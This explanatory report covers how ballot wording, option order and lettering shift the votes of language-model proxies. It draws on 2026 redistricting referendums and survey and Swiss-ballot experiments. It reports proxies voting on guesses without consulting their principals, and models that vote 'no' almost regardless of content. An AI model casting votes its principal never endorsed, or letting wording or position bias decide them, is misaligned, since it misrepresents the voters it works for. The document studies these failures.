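# How ballot wording, option order and labels affect the votes of language-model proxies

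## What is a voting proxy that infers, and what can a ballot drafter change?

A voting proxy is a software agent that casts or recommends a vote on behalf of a person, called the principal. Current proxies run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. These proxies can return a vote even when the principal has never stated a view. A proxy that does so is an inferring proxy, and it relies on its record of the principal and the words on the ballot. The proposal it votes on is the measure, and the legal text fixes the measure's content. A drafter (a legislature, an official or sometimes a judge) writes the ballot wording and has considerable freedom over its title, order, direction and vocabulary. Language models' answers to policy questions can shift with features like these, so a drafter might be able to change proxies' votes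 without changing the law they vote on.

A hypothetical voter in Maryland has told her proxy that she wants more money for teachers and would pay a higher income tax to get it, but objects to any rise in property tax. She has never mentioned redistricting, the redrawing of electoral district boundaries. In November 2026 her ballot includes Question 3, an amendment to the state constitution on the rules for congressional districts.

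### From her record to a vote

The proxy first retrieves its records on her, which include past conversations and perhaps earlier votes or a party registration, but nothing about district maps. The model then processes the ballot text to determine what the measure would do and what kind of question it raises. The drafter's choices already matter at this step because they affect which of her records seem relevant. Little in them seems relevant if the text presents the amendment as a technical clarification, but if the text presents it as a matter of fairness, something she once said about unequal school funding may.

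Next the model has to connect her stated views to the measure. She hasn't said how they relate, so the model relies on patterns in its training text. For example, people who want more school spending might lean towards one party, and that party might back the amendment. An inference like this can be right on average but still wrong about her. A party name or a well-known sponsor in the ballot text shortens the inference, because the model can go from her probable party to a vote without using the content of the measure.

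Finally, the model has to answer in the form the ballot offers, and its own tendencies can affect that answer. It may favour the first option in a list, the word "yes", or one political side, whoever the principal is.

As a simplification, the proxy's leaning is the sum of four influences: the principal's record, the measure's substance, the wording and the model's standing tendencies. Real models may not add these up so neatly, but the simplification shows when wording is likely to matter. If a principal has told her proxy at length that she detests partisan maps, her record has a large influence and no choice of adjective is likely to reverse the vote. For the woman in Maryland, the record contributes almost nothing, so even a small influence from the wording could decide the vote.

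A proxy could also decline to guess. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that votes without consulting its owner when her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and asks her clarifying questions when it is unsure. It might also guess, check the guess with her, and adjust how often it consults her. But this safeguard depends on the proxy's confidence, which the ballot text can affect. A summary that promises fairness may make a doubtful match with her record look clear, so that the proxy votes without asking her. The excerpt also describes more frequent ballots with hundreds of items, which would leave owners with far more measures they had said nothing about.

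### Advice and delegated voting

Voters today use chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked the chatbot Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options in a mayoral primary. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt later lost, and Bass and Raman advanced. Taylor had stated her politics and her aim in the conversation, so Claude had less to infer than a proxy facing a measure its principal has never discussed.

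A month before the midterms, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported on other voters who asked AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. Researchers at MIT have begun to study the practice. According to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they told the New York Times that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy, though one of the project's leaders, Adam Berinsky, warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

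Delegated voting goes further, because the proxy's answer is the vote. No public election accepts a ballot from a software proxy, although some countries let a voter appoint another person to vote for her. AI Frontiers calls authorising an AI to vote "far more speculative" than advice, and suggests that AI representation may arrive first outside government. Others have proposed AI proxies for investment funds that control shareholder votes. The technical barrier is lowest in blockchain organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens under rules written into software, because a program with the right cryptographic key can submit a vote directly. The political economist Andrew Hall has run an experiment with AI delegates.

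A voter who asks a chatbot for advice still has the ballot in front of her and can overrule the chatbot. If she delegates her vote to a proxy, the proxy may be the only reader of what the drafter wrote.

### What the drafter controls

The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 439* (2026) requires each ballot question to have a number or letter, a brief designation of its type or source, a boldface title that describes its "topic, goal, or outcome", and a condensed statement of the change in policy, in plain language that a voter can easily understand. The drafter has some choice in each of these. For example, the same redistricting amendment could be titled "Congressional District Boundaries" (a topic), "Fair Representation in Congress" (a goal, at least to its supporters) or "Removal of State Limits on Congressional Maps" (an outcome).

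In the condensed statement, or summary, the drafter chooses which effects to mention, their order and the words used to describe them. For example, "new boundaries" and "a gerrymander" (a map drawn to favour one party) may refer to the same lines. The drafter can also attach a purpose to the measure ("to restore", "to protect") and name or omit the governor, legislature or citizens' group behind it. The question can be worded as "Do you approve the act?" or "Do you reject the act?", which determines whether a supporter of the new law answers yes or no. The drafter may also choose the order and labels of the answers, although law often fixes them. Maryland, for example, prescribes the words "For the Constitutional Amendment" and "Against the Constitutional Amendment".

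A drafter can also choose whether to explain what each answer would do. The Maryland State Board of Elections' *Ballot Questions for the November 3, 2026 Election* (2026), a list the state published for comment, plainly explains what a vote for and a vote against would mean on Questions 1 and 2. For Question 3, on redistricting, it lists the options without explaining them. A proxy working from that page has to infer the effect of a vote against from a summary that describes only the amendment.

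Some of these choices are substance-preserving changes, which alter the ballot text but leave the legal effect of each outcome the same. A change qualifies if, with the legal text held fixed, the law that would result from the measure passing is the same under both versions of the ballot, and so is the law that would result from it failing. Reversing the question qualifies only if the counting rule is reversed too. If a measure needs 60 per cent in favour, the reversed question must let it pass only when 60 per cent answer "no".

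Ballot changes that preserve a measure's substance differ in how much they tell the reader. Some are strictly equivalent, meaning that anyone who understands both versions must accept both or neither. Examples include swapping the order of the options, changing their letters, and replacing "yes" with "for". If such a change alters a proxy's vote, the proxy is unreliable on that measure, because the principal's interests cannot have changed.

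Other rewordings emphasize different true facts. A district map may keep more counties whole but split the largest city, and a summary can mention either fact. A proxy that votes differently on the two summaries may be responding to something its principal would care about, so the change is not clearly an error. Still, the drafter has influenced the vote by choosing which fact to mention.

A false or misleading summary doesn't change a measure's legal effect, since the statute governs, but it gives the reader a wrong belief about that effect. A proxy could therefore cast the vote its principal would want on the measure as described and still vote against her wishes on the measure as enacted. It is hard to say where one-sided emphasis becomes deception, and in 2026 litigants in several states asked judges to decide.

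### Three redistricting ballots in 2026

States normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. President Trump urged Republican-led states to do it early, before the 2026 midterms, and some Democratic-led states responded by doing the same. Ballot questions followed in Virginia, Missouri and Maryland. Each electorate voted on a single version of its question after heavy campaigning, so the results cannot show how many votes the wording changed. However, the lawsuits provide competing descriptions of the same legal change, written by people with a real stake in it.

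In Virginia, the General Assembly drafted the ballot question. Democrats steered the referendum bill through the assembly, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia GOP lawmakers challenge referendum ballot wording over viewpoint discrimination* (2026). The statute fixed the question, which was whether to let the assembly temporarily adopt new congressional districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections", with the standard process to resume after the 2030 census. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Explanation for Proposed Constitutional Amendment* (2026) describes the standard process, in which a commission of eight legislators and eight citizens, split equally between the parties, draws the state's eleven districts once a decade.

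The amendment would do the same thing without the phrase "to restore fairness". The phrase is a premise, a claim built into the question, and whether it holds depends on the comparison. Supporters had in mind the national contest, in which Republican states had already redrawn their maps. Opponents looked at Virginia itself, where Democrats held six of the eleven seats and the new map would have favoured them in ten. Cardinal News (2026) reported in February that Republicans called the wording heavy-handed and misleading after a floor amendment that drew attention to it had failed. As a fallback, Republicans argued in their lawsuit that even if "restore fairness" were only an opinion, a statute that put it on the ballot amounted to viewpoint discrimination and breached the state constitution's free-speech protections.

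The Tazewell County Circuit Court, a trial court, found the phrase misleading and permanently barred officials from certifying the result. According to a law professor's opinion piece in Cardinal News (2026), the court ruled this way partly because the wording violated the clause of the Virginia Constitution on submitting amendments to voters. The vote had already taken place on April 21, with 51.7% voting yes. A switch from yes to no by two in every hundred voters would have reversed the result.

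The Supreme Court of Virginia then voided the referendum by four votes to three, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting plan*. The state constitution requires the assembly to pass an amendment twice, with a House of Delegates election in between, and the assembly had first passed this one after voting in that election had begun. Because of this procedural fault, the amendment would have failed under any wording. Straight Arrow News' *Virginia's high court strikes down Democrats' '10-1' map* reported that the decision restored the 2021 districts.

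Missouri's Republican legislature passed a map in 2025 that divided Kansas City among three districts in order to unseat a Democratic congressman, Emanuel Cleaver. People Not Politicians collected signatures to force a referendum, and Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, also a Republican, wrote the ballot summary. He originally asked voters whether they approve an act that repeals the "existing gerrymandered congressional plan that protects incumbent politicians", according to KCUR's *Ballot summary for statewide vote on Missouri's new congressional map*. He also wrote that the new boundaries would keep more cities and counties intact, be more compact, and "better reflect statewide voting patterns".

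The group sued. Hoskins's lawyers conceded that "gerrymandered" and "protects incumbent politicians" were argumentative, and Judge Brian Stumpe of Cole County removed both. He also struck the phrase about voting patterns as "intentionally argumentative and likely to create prejudice". He kept the claims about compactness and about keeping cities and counties intact, which the attorney general's office defended by arguing that the new map splits fewer counties and municipalities.

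Unlike "restore fairness", those claims can be checked against a map, but they are still selective. Stumpe's version doesn't mention the three-way division of Kansas City, which is just as easy to check and would push many readers toward opposing the new map. A proxy with nothing on record about redistricting would see only the two points in the map's favor.

The direction of the Missouri question could also mislead a proxy. The people who petitioned for the referendum wanted the map to fail, but the question asked voters to approve it. A proxy whose only record is that its principal signed the petition might infer that she supports the map, when most signers presumably meant to vote no.

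When Stumpe ruled, the referendum had not qualified for the ballot, and People Not Politicians had not decided whether to appeal. It later qualified as Proposition A, and on November 3 voters rejected the map 62% to 38%, according to KBIA's *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026). Missouri therefore keeps its current districts for 2028 unless the legislature draws another map. Some Republican leaders have raised that possibility, and opponents could force a referendum on the new map too, according to KJZZ's *Maryland voters set up redistricting fight for 2028* (2026).

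Maryland's Question 3, the measure on the hypothetical principal's ballot, allows the closest comparison between ballot wording and legal text. The Maryland General Assembly wrote both in *Chapter 881* (2026), after a two-day special session in August. In 2022 a judge had struck down a Democratic congressional map by applying a constitutional requirement that districts be compact and respect natural boundaries. The amendment limits that requirement to state legislative districts. It adds that nothing in the constitution, "including the Declaration of Rights" (the state's bill of rights), provides criteria for the boundaries of congressional districts. Another clause lets the legislature send disputes over congressional maps directly to the state's highest court.

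In its ballot question, the legislature described this as an amendment that "clarifies" the reach of certain standards and requires the criteria for congressional boundaries "to be determined by applicable federal laws". Republican legislators and a conservative group, the Oversight Project, challenged the question in court. On August 26 Judge Robert Thompson of Anne Arundel County blocked it, in part because he considered "clarifies" intentionally misleading (Lieb 2026, *Democratic-backed Maryland redistricting amendment can't go on November ballot, court rules*, Associated Press). A judge in Dorchester County also blocked it.

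The Supreme Court of Maryland reversed both injunctions on September 3 by five votes to two, but it agreed that the question was misleading and violated due process. According to States Newsroom's *Maryland Supreme Court says redistricting ballot question can go to voters* (2026), the majority objected in particular to the reference to "applicable federal laws". The statute makes this objection easy to understand. Federal law already bound Maryland's congressional districts, as the act's preamble acknowledges. The amendment removes the state's criteria, but a voter could conclude from the original question that the amendment imposes rules.

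The court ordered election officials to use the act's purpose paragraph instead, which states that "nothing in the Maryland Constitution provides applicable criteria" for a congressional plan. This corrected the clause about federal law. The order also replaced "members of the General Assembly" with members of the Senate and the House of Delegates, a strictly equivalent rewording because those two houses make up the assembly. It kept "clarifying", which is similar to the word Thompson had condemned.

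Justice Steven Gould, in dissent, doubted that the court had authority to draft ballot language and thought that the new text "remains misleading". He wrote that voters would not understand from it that the criteria they were removing included the guarantees of the Declaration of Rights. He was right about the omission, since the statute names the Declaration and neither version of the ballot question does. The majority evidently accepted an accurate but incomplete summary, which leaves a drafter considerable freedom to choose what to leave out.

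The late change also shows that a proxy may be voting on text that differs from the ballot's. Ballots were already in production when the order came, and Conduit Street (2026) reported that officials still had to insert the new wording and translate it into Spanish before they began mailing ballots on September 19. The Maryland State Board of Elections had published a list in August with the wording that the court later rejected. The list also cited chapter 878 for Question 3, but that chapter is the act behind Question 2. A proxy that relied on the list would have read the wrong summary, and one that looked up the law by its chapter number would have found an amendment about a judicial commission.

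Maryland voters approved Question 3 on November 3. *Question 3 Leaves Maryland's Constitution With No Test for Congressional Maps* (Phillips, 2026) reports the state's unofficial count as of November 20 as 62.06% to 37.94%, with certification due on December 3. The legislature may now draw new congressional districts for 2028 without meeting any state constitutional standard, though federal law still applies.

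## Does the order or lettering of the options change the vote?

The order and lettering of the answers are the simplest parts of a ballot to test. Swapping the order of "For the Constitutional Amendment" and "Against the Constitutional Amendment" on Maryland's Question 3 would not change what either option means, so a proxy that changed its vote in response would be making an error. Researchers have run such tests on language models since at least 2023, mostly with survey questions. Small models make this error often and large ones less often, and the rate depends heavily on how the researcher obtains the model's answer.

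### How position adds to content

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a ballot letters its answers A and B and the proxy has to reply with a letter, the vote depends on the scores of those two tokens. The principal's record and the content of the measure should determine those scores, but biases learned in training also affect them, such as a bias toward the letter A or toward whichever option came last.

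With two options, a short formula describes the effect. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Log-odds are zero at 50% and positive when "yes" is the likelier answer. Let *s* be the part of the log-odds that comes from content, and *b* the bonus an option gets for being listed first. Then:

log-odds of "yes" = *s* + *b* when "yes" comes first

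log-odds of "yes" = *s* − *b* when "yes" comes second

Suppose a proxy gives "yes" a probability of 62% when that answer is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The log-odds are 0.49 and −0.41, so *s*, half their sum, is about 0.04, and *b*, half their difference, is about 0.45. Converting *s* back into a probability gives about 51%, so the content barely favours "yes" and the position of the answers decides the vote.

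A proxy that casts the more likely answer will change its vote with the order only if *s* is smaller than *b* in absolute value. With a *b* of 0.45, that covers every vote whose corrected probability lies between 39% and 61%. If a principal's record gives an *s* of 2, her proxy assigns "yes" a probability of 92% in one order and 82% in the other, so it votes yes both times. Some proxies might instead draw their answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. The order would then slightly change the probabilities in every vote, with the largest effect near 50%.

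The formula combines the effects of position and letter, since the first option is normally also option A. A researcher can separate them by labeling the first option B and the second A. If being first adds *p* and the letter A adds *l*, then *b* equals *p* + *l* on an ordinary ballot and *p* − *l* on the relettered one.

Besides the principal's view, *s* includes the model's own tendencies. If a model tends to choose the word "yes" or favour one party, it does so wherever that answer appears on the page, so the tendency is included in *s*. Averaging over both orders removes *b* but not these tendencies.

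### The early experiments

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) report a preference for the letter A. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey on matters such as health insurance, education and employment. They put the answers in every possible order and recorded the probability of each letter, but capped the number of orders for long questions and for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. They defined "A-bias" as the departure from the rate at which an unbiased model would choose A, which is half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

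Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). It was about as strong after further training to follow instructions as before it. The bias also remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so the models favoured the letter itself wherever it appeared.

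They then averaged each model's answers over all the orders. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave nearly equal probabilities to every answer on every question. Most people in the census answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past twelve months, but the base models split almost evenly. In terms of the formula, *s* was close to zero and *b* produced nearly all of the apparent opinion. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

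Nobody had told these models whom they were answering for, and a model has no sex or health insurance of its own to report. This makes the experiment an extreme case of a proxy with nothing on record about its voter. A proxy for the woman in Maryland has her views on taxes and teachers' pay on record, so it has a little more information to use when it answers the question about districts.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that its results held when the options were put in different orders. It compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls. The study scored averages over whole sets of questions, though, and a push towards the first option probably moves some answers to the left and others to the right, so much of it cancels, which can't happen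 in a vote on a single measure.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found another reason why such comparisons can stay the same. A model seemed to resemble whichever demographic groups had the most evenly spread answers, both before and after they corrected for order. The ranking of groups could therefore stay the same even if many individual answers changed. Their correction did, however, change the ranking of the models considerably.

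*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to real voting than a survey is. It tested language models on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects in Zurich. There was one project for each combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. The researchers had Meta's LLaMA-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each play 180 voters, who had to choose exactly five projects.

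The models voted on three versions of the list: the original, the same list in reverse, and the original order with the project numbers reversed. LLaMA-2 was more sensitive to the order of the projects, and GPT-4 to their numbers. Reversing the list reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking, while reversing the numbers changed it less and left two of its top three projects at the top. GPT-4's ranking stayed fairly stable when the list was reversed, but reversing the numbers raised some of its lowest-ranked projects.

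Yang and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. LLaMA-2's ordinary ranking had a τ of −0.04 with the students' ranking, so the two were almost unrelated. For the reversed list they report −0.2, apparently also in comparison with the students' ranking. Because the content of the options had so little influence on the model's votes, a change in their order could easily change its ranking.

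They had expected a primacy effect, meaning a preference for items near the top, but a project's number did not correlate significantly with its rank in any of the three versions. With only 24 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and the largest was 0.33, so they could have missed a modest preference for one end of the list. The models may also have favoured particular numbers or places in the middle, which a test for a straight-line trend would not detect.

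The voters' explanations did not reveal these effects. One GPT-4 voter backed four cycling projects and explained that as a student it wanted a bike-friendly city. Each explanation was convincing by itself, so a principal who checked her proxy's reasoning would probably have approved it. The effect of the order appeared only when the researchers added up the votes.

The comparison with human voters is incomplete because the earlier experiment never showed the students a reordered list, so we can't tell from these data whether the models were more sensitive to order than people. The students did rank the projects much the same way under four voting methods, with an average τ of 0.81, against 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a persona for each voter, a short description based on a student's survey answers, its agreement with the students' ranking rose from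 0.39 to 0.54. The formula suggests that such a description would also weaken the order effect. These results are dated, since developers have long since replaced both models.

Some of what looks like an order effect may be general instability. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for five biases known from human surveys, and also made three kinds of edit that do not sway human respondents. Every model's answers shifted significantly after some of these edits. A model that changes its answer when the options swap places may therefore be reacting to any change in the text. Such shifts needn't favour either side, and a drafter can exploit only those that consistently favour one.

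### Newer models

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier gave newer models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and altered the questions or answers in ten ways (*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, 2025). According to Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), the study covered 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews, and almost all the models favoured options at the end of the list, a pattern called recency bias. The bias was strongest in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, which chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

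All three researchers also worked on *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for running such tests and gives results for nine of the models. The table shows the share of answers that stayed fully robust when the researchers reversed the options, and the share that did when they paraphrased the question.

| Model | Options reversed | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
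| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 66% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 2% |

Even the steadiest model in the table changed about three in ten of its answers when the options were reversed. Larger models were generally steadier, but Mistral's model with 7 billion parameters did better than Meta's with 70 billion. Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-7B changed more answers after a paraphrase than after a reversal, so someone drafting a ballot for those two might sway more votes by changing the wording.

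The percentages would probably be better on a yes/no ballot. Many World Values Survey questions offer a scale, and a move from "very important" to "rather important" presumably counts as a failure, though it wouldn't change a vote in favour.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the work of a proxy. They gave descriptions of real survey respondents to ten versions of open models and asked the models how each person had voted or what that person thought. The data covered the 2016 US election, the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and seven questions about social change. Each question came in four forms, with the options in original or reversed order and either spelled out or lettered.

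Fleiss's κ measures agreement among the four forms, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When models had to write out one of the permitted answers, κ was 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion parameters, 0.49 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.18 for the smallest.

If two answers to a question were equally common, a value of 0.74 would mean that two randomly chosen forms of the ballot gave the same vote for about 87% of principals and different votes for about 13%. These percentages are illustrative, not experimental results, and they combine the effects of order and lettering. The total could move by at most roughly 13 percentage points, and it would not move at all if as many votes switched from yes to no as from no to yes.

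An inferring proxy might well do worse. Many of the descriptions included the person's party and ideology, which strongly predict how someone votes for president. They would be less predictive for an unfamiliar amendment, so *s* would be smaller and option order could affect the vote more.

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models have generally been steadier, so a proxy built on a leading 2026 model probably makes fewer of these errors, though it is hard to say how many fewer. A cheap proxy may still run on a small model.

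### Token probabilities and written answers

Researchers can get a vote from a model in two main ways. They can look at the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters just before it writes anything, as Santurkar et al. and Dominguez-Olmedo et al. did, or they can let it write and take the answer from the text.

The method used to read a model's answer makes a large difference. With the same large models and the same four forms of each question, Ahnert and colleagues obtained a κ of 0.27 when they took the answer from the probabilities of the first token, and 0.76 when they let the model answer freely and then had it sort its own answer into one of the options. The first-token result is lower partly because models often begin with something like "My answer is", which makes the first token's probabilities a poor guide to the answer that follows. Restricting the first token to valid answers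 raised κ to 0.53.

Asking the model to reason before choosing did not help further, and κ was slightly lower (0.69) than when it chose straight away (0.74). So a proxy that reasons in writing before it votes is not obviously safer from order effects than one that just votes.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found a less uniform advantage for written answers. On 206 questions from the World Values Survey, they reversed which label went with which answer and, in a separate test, replaced the letters with numbers. Written answers were steadier than token probabilities in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in every model. The steadiest method was to compute the probability of each complete answer, for example "A. Strongly agree" rather than just "A". Larger models were steadier with every method. Models that were sensitive to order and labels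 also tended to be sensitive to the style of the instructions, so a quick order test may be a fair guide to how reliable a proxy is in general.

A proxy's votes can also be steady because it ignores the person it represents. Shen and colleagues give the example of an imaginary method that always assigns every option the same probability. Reordering the options would never change its output, but it would be useless. They also tested whether telling a model which country a person came from moved its answers towards those of that country's population. In some models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, written answers moved less than token probabilities did. Anyone choosing a method for a proxy would have to test both whether it gives the same answers after irrelevant changes to the ballot and whether it responds to relevant facts about the voter.

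The early figures based on token probabilities probably exaggerate the effect of order on a real proxy. A proxy has to submit a written answer, and large models' written answers have been more consistent than their token probabilities.

### The order of the questions

Ballots usually carry several measures. If a proxy answers them all in one conversation, its answer to Question 1 is part of the text it reads when it answers Question 2. Fixing the order of the options within each question doesn't prevent this, so the order of the measures needs a separate test.

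Order affects people's answers too. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his name came first and 57% when it came after Gore's. For Gore, 68% said yes when his name came first and 60% when it came second. But the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

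This regularity is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". It states that the probability of answering yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. Written as a formula:

*q* = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

The prediction comes from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. Probability theory does not require it, because different people answer in each order. Kang recounts that psychologists found it held closely in 72 sets of human data.

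Kang proves that a simple habit of repetition can produce the equality without quantum mathematics. Suppose a voter repeats her previous answer with probability *r* and otherwise judges the second question independently. Her two answers can differ only when she doesn't repeat herself, and the chance that they differ is the same in both orders, so *q* is zero. The order still changes the results. If *r* is 0.2, a measure that would get 40% by itself gets 46% after one that gets 70%. Human order effects don't follow this pattern, but a proxy with such a habit would favor any measure that came right after a more popular one.

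Kang tested the equality on one small model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from classic surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, he asked one question and recorded the probabilities of its two answers. He then entered each answer into the conversation and asked the other question after it. He repeated this with the questions in the opposite order. The equality held, meaning that *q* stayed within two percentage points of zero, for five pairs and failed for the other 13.

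Those verdicts are weak evidence about the model because, as Kang stresses, the answers in 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that most of the recorded probabilities were above 99% for one answer. The equality describes how answers spread across a population, and a model that is nearly certain every time has no spread to examine. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent from a given year, some answers changed completely, but seven of the eight pairs he tried this on stayed saturated.

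For a ballot, the raw shifts in the answers are more useful than *q*. In 12 of the 18 pairs, the probability of a "yes" to at least one question changed by more than 30 percentage points depending on whether that question came first or second. In one of the new pairs, the model almost always answered no to a question when it came first and almost always yes when it came second. Another pair satisfied the equality because the two answers always matched, but the chance of a yes to both was 39% in one order and zero in the other.

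The lettering mattered here as well. Kang ran 13 of the pairs twice, swapping which answer was A and which was B, and the verdict on the equality changed for four of them. At some points the swap turned a nearly certain answer into its opposite. If a proxy is 99% sure of "yes" under one arrangement and 99% sure of "no" under the other, the formula gives an *s* of zero, meaning the content favours neither side, and a *b* of about 4.6.

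This undermines the safeguard in which a proxy asks its principal only when it is unsure. The proxy would read one version of the ballot, be 99% certain of its choice and vote without consulting her. A high probability in one arrangement does not show that the content of the options determined the vote, so the proxy would have to try the other arrangement to find out.

Kang's results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and he used the probabilities of single letters, the method that Ahnert and colleagues found least consistent. His results show that the order of the measures could change a proxy's votes drastically, but not how often this would happen with a large model.

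Larger models seem less affected, though the evidence concerns the presence of other questions more than their order. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study, who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models answered the questions one by one in a single conversation, all at once in a single reply, or each in a fresh conversation. Llama-3.3-70B's average error was about 18 points with each method, varying by less than one point. Averages can hide changes in individual answers, but these give no sign that earlier questions greatly increase a large model's error when it has a description of the person.

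A fresh conversation for each measure would rule out question-order effects, because the proxy would never see its other answers. But this takes longer. The Llama model needed about 3 hours 20 minutes to answer this way, compared with about 1 hour 35 minutes to answer everything at once. The difference would hardly matter on a ballot with three questions, but some advocates of AI proxies imagine frequent ballots with hundreds of items, which would give an operator a reason to put all the measures into one prompt.

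## How do models vote on real ballot questions, and does it matter which side is "yes"?

Averaging a proxy's answers over both option orders does not remove a preference for answering "no". *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested for this preference by putting 48 Swiss federal votes to nine leading language models. Two of the models voted no on nearly everything.

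### Forty-eight Swiss votes

Swiss citizens vote on federal measures four times a year. Before each vote they receive an official booklet with a summary, background, the arguments on both sides and the government's recommendation. Barmettler used the booklets for votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects such as taxes, health care and immigration. He left out two votes because "yes" and "no" did not mean support and opposition.

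Each model received each measure in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths: the summary alone, the summary with factual background, and the whole text with the arguments for and against. Barmettler instructed the models to answer with one word, yes or no, in the language of the booklet. He set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. Some booklets lacked a chapter that the longer versions needed, so the experiment produced 5,094 of a possible 5,184 responses.

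His main results come from the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on almost all of these, which leaves eight models. Grok 4.20, from the American company xAI, voted yes on 3 of the 48 measures (6%), and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, voted yes on 8 (17%). The other six voted yes on between 45% and 65% of the measures, and none of their rates differed significantly from 50%.

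Barmettler's figures for how often each model sided with the majority imply that Swiss voters accepted 22 of the 48 measures. A voter who always said no would therefore have sided with the majority 26 times, compared with 29 for Grok.

Barmettler then checked whether the two models were rejecting one side's politics. A yes was the progressive answer on 23 of the measures and the conservative answer on 17. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. Neither difference is significant, though a test on only 40 measures could easily miss a moderate political lean. Barmettler calls this tendency to reject both sides' proposals change-aversion.

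The models were still responding to something besides the word "no". The same figures imply that all three of Grok's yes votes, and all eight of Mistral's, went to measures that the voters accepted. If Mistral had picked eight measures at random, that would have happened about once in 1,200 tries. It looks as though "no" started with a large advantage, and only the most acceptable proposals overcame it. (Mistral may also have remembered some of the results, a possibility discussed below.)

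Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the parties of the left, as earlier studies had found. On the ballots, most of them were closest to the centre. On average, the eight models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the ballots. These gaps are only roughly comparable because the two tests used different answer scales. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the ballots.

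The explanation Barmettler finds most useful is that the left recommends change more often. A model that becomes less likely to support a proposal when it comes with costs will then seem to move towards the centre, even if it doesn't favour the centre's politics any more than before. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a proxy by its score on a political questionnaire would learn little about how it votes.

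### Language, length and refusals

For each model, the table shows the share of measures it voted yes on when reading the summary in each language, and the share on which it gave the same answer in every language, excluding refusals.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
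| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

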